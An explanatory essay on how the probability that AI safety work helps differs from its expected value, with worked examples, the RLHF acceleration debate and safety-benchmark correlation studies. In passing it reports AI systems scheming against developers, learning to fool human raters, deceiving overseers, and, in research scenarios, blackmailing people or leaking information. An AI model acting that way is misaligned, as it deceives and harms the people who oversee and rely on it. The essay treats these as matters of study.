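# Probability of net benefit and expected value in judging AI safety work

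## What it means to call AI safety work net positive

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a charitable funder for a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models. He called Anthropic "net positive in expectation for the world", and added in the same paragraph that he was "less sure than I'd like to be" that it is net good.

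The two remarks are compatible because they can refer to different quantities. An expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, so it depends on how large the good and the harm would be. The probability of net benefit is the chance that the good outweighs the harm by any amount. "Is this work net positive?" can refer to either quantity, and one person may reasonably answer yes for one and be unsure about the other.

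AI safety work is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ safety teams that do both and also guard the models against theft and sabotage. People in policy work on regulation, disclosure rules and agreements to slow development. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder that Carlsmith left, listed 39 such projects in a 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In one of them, researchers train deliberately deceptive models to learn how to catch deception.

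Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes the catastrophe that most of these people have in mind. Within a few years, there may be AI agents that are smarter than anyone alive, with different drives from their overseers and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. They might permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone. Many in the field also fear that a small group of people will use AI to seize power.

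Work against these dangers can itself do harm, and these are the main ways:

- It can speed up AI progress, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.
- It can intensify competition, when a safety-minded company joins the race at the frontier and its rivals hurry to keep up.
- It can give false assurance, so that companies and governments press on when they should have stopped.
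- It can displace better work, by drawing people and money towards a method or an employer that turns out to be the wrong one.

Such worries became very public in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction. Shaya Zarkesh, an early Anthropic employee, addressed net benefit more directly in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which gives a loss of confidence "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" as one reason for quitting.

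### Net benefit and the baseline

Let X be the net benefit of a piece of work, which may be a whole company, a grant, or one person's job. X is the value of how the world goes if people do the work minus the value of the baseline, which is how the world would go without it. X is positive if the work helps overall, negative if it harms overall, and zero if it makes no difference.

Nobody knows X beforehand, and usually nobody knows it afterwards either, because only one of the two worlds ever comes about. X is therefore a random variable, a quantity that could take any of many values, each with some probability. (The probabilities here are degrees of belief. There is no long run of AI transitions in which to count frequencies.) Two summaries of X matter for what follows:

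- The **probability of net benefit**, Pr(X > 0), is the total probability of all the cases in which X is above zero.
- The **expected value**, E[X], is the average of all the possible values of X, in which each value counts in proportion to its probability.

A case in which the work helps a little and an equally likely case in which it averts extinction add the same amount to Pr(X > 0), but the first adds far less to E[X].

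These definitions don't specify a baseline, so whoever makes the judgement has to choose one, and people choose differently. Carlsmith compared the present AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and felt worse about the version without it. He added in a footnote that one must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic could compare well with a world in which those people never took up AI, but badly with one in which they are spread over universities, governments and rival labs. Zarkesh also asks about a world without Anthropic, and is less reassured than Carlsmith.

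Whether a single employee's safety work is net positive depends on what it is compared with. Benton reports that many safety researchers at AI companies feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. They are comparing themselves with their likely replacements. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, instead compares the job at the lab with the next best job. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he concedes that lab employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he argues that their safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that organisations such as his own non-profit, LawZero, are short of people like them. A researcher might well do more good than her replacement would but less than she would have done elsewhere, in which case Benton's former colleagues and Bengio would both be right.

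An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A researcher can either test AI models for an independent evaluator or help draft AI legislation, and the post she turns down will stay empty. The table gives the value of each job, in arbitrary units, compared with her doing neither.

| What happens | Probability | Testing | Drafting | Testing minus drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments regulate AI firmly | 40% | +1 | +2 | −1 |
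| Governments hold back, but labs improve their own practices | 20% | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Nobody acts on either kind of work | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both backfire: the tests reassure people wrongly, and the law is a bad one | 20% | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Compared with doing nothing, testing has a 60% probability of net benefit and an expected value of 0.8. Compared with the drafting job, it has a 40% probability of net benefit and an expected value of 0.2. The figures differ only because the baseline does. Testing would probably not improve on the drafting job, but it is still the better choice on average.

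The two quantities also behave differently when the baseline changes. Compared with doing nothing, testing has an expected value of 0.8 and drafting 0.6, so testing is worth 0.2 more than drafting. Each job also has a 60% chance of helping compared with doing nothing, but she cannot calculate the chance that testing beats drafting from those two figures. For that she has to know how both jobs would fare in the same circumstances, which is much harder to predict.

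### Counting the cases with no effect

Compared with doing nothing, testing helps in 60% of cases, does harm in 20% and makes no difference in the other 20%, which occupy one row of the table. A listener who hears "60% likely to be net positive" and infers a 40% chance of harm has doubled the actual chance. If the researcher counts only the cases in which her work matters, the probability that it is net positive rises to 75%.

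Both ways of counting appear in the 80,000 Hours interview. The host, Rob Wiblin, first asks whether one can be 60% confident that a project will help, with the other 40% covering outcomes that are "neutral or harmful". A few minutes later he suggests odds of about 60/40 for work such as alignment and security, judged 20 to 50 years later, but adds that by far the most likely result is that the work does not matter. These odds therefore apply only to cases where the work matters. If those were one case in ten, to pick a number for illustration, the work would help in 6% of all cases, do harm in 4% and change nothing in 90%. By the definition above, its probability of net benefit would be 6%.

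Karnofsky thought even 51/49 too hopeful and preferred "50+ε%", just above even. Luc Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, paraphrase this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The paraphrase is fair only if the chance of no effect is close to zero. That may be true on Karnofsky's timescale, because he was speaking of people who hope to improve the next several billion years, and hardly any action would have no effect over that long. Many projects plausibly have no effect over a few decades. Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for effects of smaller scope. A stated probability therefore also depends on how far ahead the speaker is looking and how small an effect they would count as no effect.

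Work that reduces a risk can have a low probability of net benefit even when almost everyone would call it good. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of human extinction from 20% to 19%, never causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and has no other effects. In about one future in a hundred, it saves everybody. In the rest, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the project. The probability of net benefit is therefore 1%. Someone who calls the project "almost certainly net positive" is sure that it lowers the risk. That confidence is reasonable, but it concerns a different X, in which the value of a world depends on its level of risk at some moment rather than on how things finally turn out.

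### What people mistake for it

The most familiar percentage in discussions of AI risk is the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. Benton reports that Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is greater than 10%. Both figures describe how the world may go with safety work already in it, so neither is the probability that safety work does harm. X is the difference between that world and the baseline, where a catastrophe is also possible. A high probability of catastrophe raises the stakes of safety work but does not settle whether the work will help. This is why Carlsmith can hold without contradiction that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction and that it is net positive in expectation. If the same disaster would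 have happened without Anthropic, the company's part in it, however direct, does not make X negative. Conversely, a person who thinks the danger is slight may expect safety work to do harm on balance, because it delays useful technology for little in return.

People working on a project can easily confuse its chance of achieving its own aim with its chance of doing good, because they spend their days thinking about whether it will achieve that aim. Brinkman and colleagues use the term "hidden failure" for a project that has no good effect when the people running it do not realise this. In their account, impact requires both adoption and effectiveness. Adoption is fairly easy to observe through users, citations and funding. It is much harder to see whether the adopted work makes the world safer, and there is no equivalent of the market signal by which a company learns that nobody wants its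 product. A project may therefore make matters worse even though it looks like a success to everyone involved.

Karnofsky's example is research on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its developers. The research might generate so much excitement that labs adopt the resulting method instead of another. If that method then fails and the other would have worked, the harm is enormous. Or the method might work, and people might conclude that the problem is closer to solved than it is and turn to other things. In that case the research may still be net negative, even though it succeeded. Conversely, a failed experiment can be very valuable if it steers others away from a dead end. Asking an applicant how likely the work is to succeed therefore doesn't tell a funder how likely it is to be net positive.

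A person's confidence in an estimate is also separate from the probability itself. Anyone can be quite sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Karnofsky takes a somewhat similar position on the very long run. He firmly believes that anyone who feels confident of improving the next several billion years is wrong, and he expects further reflection to bring the odds nearer to even. Someone else might honestly say 60% after an afternoon's thought and 45% the following week, because they had little basis for the first estimate.

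Carlsmith has more than one kind of doubt. He mentions the "standard sorts of sign-uncertainty" that affect most action on AI, meaning the difficulty of knowing whether an act will turn out to have helped or harmed. But he says he is less sure than he would like "even beyond" these, right after complaining about how complicated the arguments over Anthropic's expected impact are. So he may also be unsure about the average itself. He judges E[X] to be above zero but suspects that a better analysis might show otherwise. Zarkesh's lost confidence can be read in similar ways. Zarkesh may now believe that Anthropic has more likely than not made the world worse, or may only no longer find the old arguments that it made the world better persuasive.

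## How likelihood and size combine into an expected value

Someone can think that a piece of work will probably help and still judge its expected value to be negative. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives an example from finance. A manager asks a trader whether the market is going up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager then looks at the firm's positions, finds that the trader has bet on a fall, and gets angry. The trader's answer and his bet are consistent, because he thinks a rise is more likely but also sees a small chance of a very large fall, which makes a bet against the market profitable on average.

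Suppose the market has a 95% chance of rising by 1% and a 5% chance of falling by 30%. The average change is 0.95% − 1.5% = −0.55%. A trader who repeatedly bets on a fall will lose money 95% of the time but still make a profit in the long run.

The manager had treated a forecast as if it were a payoff. Taleb, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, points out that a yes-or-no belief corresponds to a bet that pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The probability of net benefit is the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if X is above zero and 0 otherwise. It is therefore also an average, but it ignores the size of X, so causing extinction counts the same as having no effect.

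Unlike the trader, a researcher who expects a project to do harm on average cannot bet against it. She can only leave it alone. The opposite case, where success is unlikely but the work is still worth doing, is often more important for her. Taleb gives the example of a financial option that is a good buy despite having less than a 1 in 1000 chance of ever paying off.

### The break-even probability

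Take first a piece of work that is certain to either help or harm. Let p be the probability of net benefit, so that the probability of harm is 1 − p. Let the upside U be the average size of the effect if it is good, and the downside D the average size if it is bad, both written as positive numbers. The good cases add p × U to the expected value, and the bad cases take away (1 − p) × D. Hence:

E[X] = pU − (1 − p)D

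This equation is exact as long as U is the true average of the benefits, even if they range from trivial to enormous.

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the expected value is zero. At that point pU = (1 − p)D. Adding pD to both sides gives p(U + D) = D, and so:

break-even probability = D / (U + D)

If p is higher than the break-even probability, the expected value is positive. Only the ratio of U to D affects this, so both can be measured in lives, dollars or a less well-defined unit. The table gives the break-even probability for four ratios, and the expected value, in multiples of D, of work that has a 50% or 60% chance of helping.

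| U/D | Break-even probability | Expected value if p = 50% | Expected value if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5 | 5.6 |

D/(U + D) equals one half only when U equals D. So anyone who asks only whether some work is more likely than not to help assumes, usually without noticing, that the good and the harm would be equally large.

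People do state such probabilities without sizes. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives "maybe 60%" as the chance that AI safety work as a whole has been net positive so far. At 60%, the expected value is positive if the harm in the net-negative case is less than one and a half times as large as the benefit in the net-positive case. The post describes many kinds of harm but does not estimate their size, so its 60% could belong in any row of the table.

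Karnofsky's "50+ε%" is an even more extreme case. At exactly even odds, the expected value is (U − D)/2, so it depends only on the sizes of U and D. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes a passage in which he also calls AI safety "high impact" and says he is excited to work in it. This is consistent with nearly even odds, because even if U and D are equal, a 51% chance of helping gives an expected value of 0.02U, which is large if U is measured on the scale of the next several billion years.

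The opposite mistake is to count the upside and forget the downside. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, another LessWrong post, finds this mistake in a framework that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems, which multiplies the scale of a problem by how neglected and how solvable it is. All three concern the good that a solution would do. The post sensibly proposes that assessors of AI safety research add a factor for uncertainty about whether the impact is good or bad. If that factor is a positive multiplier, though, it can shrink a score but can't make it negative. Some projects deserve a negative score, so the downside has to be subtracted, as in the formula.

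### Adding the chance of no effect

Much safety work will make no difference. Let a be the probability of benefit and b the probability of harm, with the remaining probability, 1 − a − b, going to no effect. Since the size of no effect is zero, it adds nothing to the sum:

E[X] = aU − bD

The expected value is positive whenever a/b is greater than D/U. A high chance of no effect makes the expected value smaller, but cannot turn it from positive to negative. Among cases where the work has an effect, the break-even probability of benefit is still D/(U + D). Across all cases, it falls to D/(U + D) multiplied by the chance that the work has an effect.

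For the testing job in the earlier example, a is 60%, U is about 1.67, b is 20% and D is 1, so the formula gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, as before.

A more dramatic example comes from *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good. It compares three options. The first has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. The second has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The third has a 3% chance of saving 1,200 and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. Their expected values are 9.9, 12 and 18 lives. Ranking by expected value therefore puts the option that might kill 1,800 people first and the one with a 99% probability of net benefit last.

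Rethink Priorities adds that the person choosing may not be sure of the probabilities in the last option. If the chance of causing the deaths is 2% instead of 1%, the option saves 36 lives and causes 36 deaths on average, so its expected value is zero. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance without a record of similar cases.

### The inputs for an AI misalignment project

Rethink Priorities has also built a calculator, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, into which users put such numbers for charitable projects of many kinds. One of the ready-made examples is a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A comment under *Assessment of AI safety agendas* reports the values already filled in for it. The project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there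 is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. The calculation goes as follows:

- The chance of any effect is 100% − 97.3% = 2.7%.
- The probability of net benefit is 70% of 2.7%, or about 1.9%.
- The probability of harm is 30% of 2.7%, or about 0.8%.
- The expected value is 0.0189 × U − 0.0081 × 0.3U, or about 1.65% of U.

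This project falls far short of a "more likely than not" test, yet its expected value is well above zero. If the harm D is 0.3 times the benefit U, the work breaks even when 23% of its effects are good, and here 70% are. At 70%, the expected value would fall to zero only if the harm were two and a third times the benefit, nearly eight times the value in the calculator.

The $8 billion would also have value if people spent it elsewhere. If the baseline is that other use, we have to subtract its value from the project's expected value, and the project is better only if the alternative is worth less than 1.65% of U. The 97.3% of cases in which the project has no effect then count as losses.

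These inputs are placeholders, and Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in them. Its staff had hoped to supply values that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but they could not agree on any and decided to distance themselves from the defaults. The documentation does confirm the structure of the calculation, in which a simulated project can help, do nothing or backfire. Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk they are meant to lower. Users discussing the documentation complained about a 3% chance of success for the AI megaproject, which roughly matches the first input. The 3% is presumably 2.7% rounded, although 2.7% is the chance of any effect, good or bad.

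In reply to that complaint, a member of the team defended a low figure, arguing that the technical problems may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money is not needed, and that getting a solution adopted would be politically daunting. The reply conceded that a somewhat higher chance of having an impact, and a lower chance of that impact being good, would also be plausible. If, for illustration, the project has a 10% chance of an effect and 55% of effects are good, the probability of harm rises from 0.8% to 4.5%. The project would then look much worse to someone who considered only the danger of backfiring, but its expected value also rises, from 1.65% to about 4.2% of U.

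The 1.9% is also only the chance that the project lowers the risk. The chance that it prevents a catastrophe is smaller, as with the earlier project that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Rethink Priorities counts no benefit in simulated futures where no disaster was coming or where the disaster happens anyway.

In a companion report, Rethink Priorities uses the same kinds of input for twelve imaginary projects to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its whole future. Each project costs $100 million. Four of them show how little one can learn from the probability alone. The amounts are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per $1 billion spent.

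| Reduction if the project works | Chance that it lowers the risk | Chance that it raises the risk | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 5 | 11% | 9% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 81% | 9% | 1.6 |
| 50 to 150 | 11% | 9% | 6.9 |

The top and bottom rows have identical probabilities, but their expected reductions differ by a factor of more than thirty. The project with an 81% chance of lowering the risk is over seven times as likely to help as the bottom-row project, but achieves less than a quarter as much on average.

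The expected values are all positive because the assumptions rule out negative ones, so they are not evidence that such projects do good. Rethink Priorities caps the harm from a backfire at a fraction of the benefit from success, which keeps the break-even probability below 50%. It then assumes that each project's effect, if it has one, is at least 55% likely to be good. The report lists both the cap and the positive expected values among the assumptions that favour work on existential risk.

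### Whether the sizes are too uncertain to use

Bringing in U and D may seem pointless if they are as uncertain as p. *Quotes*, a post that collects recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the upsides and downsides precisely enough to call a project positive or negative in expectation without "making an arbitrary call".

Leaving out the sizes still involves an arbitrary assumption. Judging a project by whether p is above one half gives the same verdicts as assuming that the benefit U equals the harm D, and if nobody knows their ratio, there is no particular reason to think it is 1. The formula can also be used without exact sizes. A project with a 90% chance of helping has a positive expected value if the harm would be less than nine times as large as the benefit, and people who could not put a number on either may still be able to judge whether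 it would be.

When the size of a benefit or harm is uncertain, its average size can be used to calculate the expected value. Suppose that U is 1 and that D, if harm occurs, is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The average harm is then 5, for which the break-even probability is 83%. Averaging the break-even probabilities for the two values of D, 50% and 90%, would give 70%, which is too low. A project with a 75% chance of helping would exceed 70%, but its expected value is 0.75 − 1.25, or −0.5.

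None of this helps someone who can give only wide ranges for p, U and D, since the expected value may then be a range that includes zero. If it does, the doubt in *Quotes* is justified, and neither the formula nor p alone can give a verdict.

A better argument for keeping to the probability is that people can at least state it honestly, whereas sizes are easy to exaggerate. In the comments on the cross-cause model's documentation, one reader values humanity's survival through the coming dangerous period at the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives, and fears that the model undervalues long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. Another replies that a future of such value requires an almost inconceivably low risk of catastrophe for a very long time. Rethink Priorities counts only the next thousand years by default. If U can be any of these, an advocate can make almost any project look worthwhile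 by choosing a big enough future.

The exaggeration mostly cancels out, though, when the question is whether the work is good or bad. If the benefit is an extinction prevented and the harm is an extinction caused, the value of the future multiplies both U and D, so their ratio is the same whether that value is 10^10 lives or 10^70. The huge number matters when someone compares the project with, say, malaria nets, whose benefits do not grow with it. Someone who distrusts such numbers can therefore still say how bad a failure would be compared with a success.

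The cancellation depends on backfires being no more common in the futures where most is at stake. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value might be "massively negative". In the formula, D would then be far larger than 0.3U, even if each backfire raised the risk by only 30% as much as a success lowered it.

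A probability of net benefit is probably not so easy to state honestly, either. A weather forecaster who says 30% can check how often it rained on such days, but nobody can do this for the net benefit of AI safety work. Even where people can check, a good record of yes-or-no forecasts does not guarantee good decisions about payoffs, particularly where extreme outcomes are common, as Taleb argues. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* attaches "very low credal resilience" to its own 60%, meaning that a new argument could easily shift it.

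The probability of net benefit can also change greatly because of effects that hardly matter. A project might have a 2% chance of a large benefit and a 98% chance of no effect. If it would instead do a tiny amount of good in that 98% of cases, the probability of net benefit would rise from 2% to 100%, but the expected value would barely change.

### When the probability is enough

The two-outcome formula needs the probability of net benefit, the size of the benefit and the size of the harm, but sometimes rough estimates of the two sizes are enough to tell whether the expected value is positive. If the benefit and the harm are about equally large, the test is whether the work is more likely than not to help. If all one knows is that neither is more than twice as large as the other, the break-even probability lies between 33% and 67%. A 75% chance of helping then makes the expected value positive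 and a 25% chance makes it negative, but at 60% it could be either. When the probability is very high, even much rougher estimates can be enough. At 95%, the harm would have to be nineteen times as large as the benefit to cancel it.

The probability is also a good guide for choosing between projects with similar stakes. The imaginary projects in the second and third rows of the table have the same chance of having any effect and the same sizes of benefit and harm. They differ only in how likely the effect is to be good. The expected reduction is twice as large for the project with a 90% chance as for the one with a 55% chance.

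Under the formula, a change in p also affects the expected value more when the stakes are higher. Each percentage point of probability moved from harm to benefit adds 1% of U + D to the expected value, because it adds 1% of the upside and removes 1% of the downside. For a project with an upside of 4 and a downside of 1, a redesign that raises the chance of helping from 50% to 60% raises the expected value from 1.5 to 2, an increase of a third.

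## Why the good and the harm may differ in size

Arithmetic and research on AI models provide a little information about how large the upside and downside of safety work can be. Beyond that, the estimates depend on how good a future one expects the work to save.

### The limit set by existing risk

Let r be the probability of catastrophe if nobody does the work. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the work can lower this one by at most r and raise it by at most 1 − r. If r is 10%, the work can reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points but could increase it by up to 90. If r is 90%, these limits are reversed.

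If a project would either make the world entirely safe or doom it for certain, its upside U is r, the existing risk of doom, and its downside D is 1 − r. The break-even probability, D/(U + D), is therefore 1 − r. If the existing risk is 10%, the project needs a 90% chance of going well to break even. If the risk is 90%, a 10% chance is enough, because someone who thinks doom is nearly certain has little to lose.

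No real project comes close to these limits, so the limits are poor estimates of a project's upside and downside. A more realistic assumption is that success divides the odds of catastrophe by some factor and failure multiplies them by the same factor. (A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9.) The table gives the results when r is 10%.

| Factor | Success lowers the risk by | Failure raises the risk by | Break-even probability |
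|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 points | 42.6 points | 83% |
| 2 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 63% |
| 1.01 | 0.089 points | 0.090 points | 50% |

When r is 90%, the two middle columns change places and the break-even probabilities become 17%, 37% and 50%. The asymmetry is therefore large only for work with a large effect, so it matters when judging an international treaty or the whole field of AI safety. One more researcher probably changes the odds by far less than 1%. On this assumption, a failure on that scale does about as much harm as a success does good, whatever r is.

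One can also easily use the wrong r, because the right value depends on what is being judged. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% already takes existing safety work into account, so it suits judging one more researcher. Judging the whole field requires the risk in a world without any of this work, which is higher than Hubinger's figure if the field has helped and lower if it has done harm. One would therefore have to know the field's effect before one could state the limit on that effect.

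### The dispute over RLHF

The best-documented argument about the actual sizes of the good and the harm concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano and others developed the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and set off a rush of investment in AI.

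Early in 2023, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers could not get far with the harder problems of alignment until they had a basic solution working. For instance, many of them fear that a model trained on human approval will learn to fool the people who approve, which is hard to study without training such models. More ambitious schemes, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, build on the same techniques.

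He thought the harm was small. In his view, RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, because developers could do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good answers, and others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He thought holding it back might even have backfired, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

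In the comments under Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated the harm to be much greater. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was using a broad count of total AI investment, $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly into pursuing human-level AI.

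Another commenter argued that the research could not have been net positive. The commenter reasoned that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it was net negative because it advanced capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and that a negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects".

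To use the estimates in weeks, one also has to know how much risk a week of acceleration adds. If, for illustration, an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, four weeks of acceleration would add about 0.15 points of risk, and 16 weeks about 0.6. If RLHF caused all of the acceleration, the research would have had to lower the risk by more than that in other ways to be good on balance. Christiano thought that a week's delay in 2018 would have been worth little, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk.

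The two also disagreed about how much ChatGPT owed to RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's chat format and ease of use. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that became known as Sydney, apparently without RLHF, and it soon became notorious for aggressive replies. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

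Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, revisits the question in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already learned from examples of good answers, as Ngo says it had. The result may also overstate the benefit of RLHF, because the small model had been rewarded in training for pleasing those raters. The account of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is better evidence. He had expected RLHF to fail on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but after it worked he concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

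Christiano therefore probably underrated the commercial value of RLHF. His argument that others would soon have developed it is harder to dismiss. Ngo objects that the people most likely to have done so were also safety-minded researchers, who justified their work with the same argument. He also disputes the claim that faster progress now makes later progress less abrupt. Safety researchers have used this claim to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would hold AI back. Ngo adds that many of them now take seriously the idea that AI will soon improve its own software very rapidly, in which case the earlier progress only made this happen sooner.

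In Ngo's history, much of the acceleration came from building language models to test alignment methods. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano conceded something similar in 2023, saying that the best argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people's role in training language models, not about RLHF. Yet Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doubts he can reason reliably about consequences on that scale. The case for a large downside is stronger than it was in 2023, but there is still no agreed figure for the upside.

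### Whether safety research raises capability

RLHF is only one method, and it may be atypical. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at safety benchmarks in general, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress on safety. They suspected that many of these tests reward models simply for being more capable, which would let a company present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

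They first took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

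| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AIs) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | −31.4% |
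| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability.

A high correlation between models' capabilities and their scores on a safety test reduces the potential benefit of research on the problem it measures. If more capable models will do better on the test anyway, research aimed at raising the score adds little. A strongly negative correlation suggests that the problem will grow as AI improves, so a solution would be worth more.

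The correlations show much less about the downside, because they compare different models and don't show what happens to a model's capability when researchers make it safer. Taller children read better because height and reading both come with age, but reading lessons don't make a child taller. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund for alignment research, overlooks this difference. It uses the correlation from Ren and colleagues to measure how much of each grant would leak into capability. In its model, a fund with high enough leakage is worse than no fund. That is correct if the leakage is known, but a correlation of 80% does not mean that 80% of the money goes to making AI more capable.

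Two 2026 papers also show that the correlations depend heavily on details of the tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents have done. Its headline score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly cleared harmless records, the correlation was 16%. It had been 85% for the first nine models and fell as they added more. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. Scores on one popular bias test correlate more closely with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests.

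People disagree about whether more capable models are safer. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models did worse in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −44% across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary reports from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more on their own initiative or are easier to attack.

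Testing a model before and after changing it gives better evidence about the downside. In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents as researchers to devise training methods against ten common failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The methods improved safety scores while preserving capability, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly finds that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would predict. It is therefore possible to improve safety without improving capability, at least as far as tests can show.

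However, a method can speed up AI without changing any test score. Habryka objected to RLHF mainly because it made models fit to sell. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents were also doing research, and Ngo argues that making AI better at alignment research is very similar to making it better at capabilities research. Some effects on capability itself are also unknown. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists as an open question how often training a model to make fewer things up also improves the abilities it would need to deceive its developers.

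*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that one should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. An alignment tax is the capability that developers give up to make a model safe. If the tax is negative, safety methods improve the product, so even careless companies will want them, but those methods will also speed up AI development.

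*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that a positive tax is also dangerous, because unless the law requires costly safety methods, only cautious labs will adopt them, and these labs will then lose the lead to reckless ones. The argument assumes that safety measures slow a lab down considerably, which its author calls perhaps the weakest premise. If the argument holds, safety research can do harm without making any model more capable.

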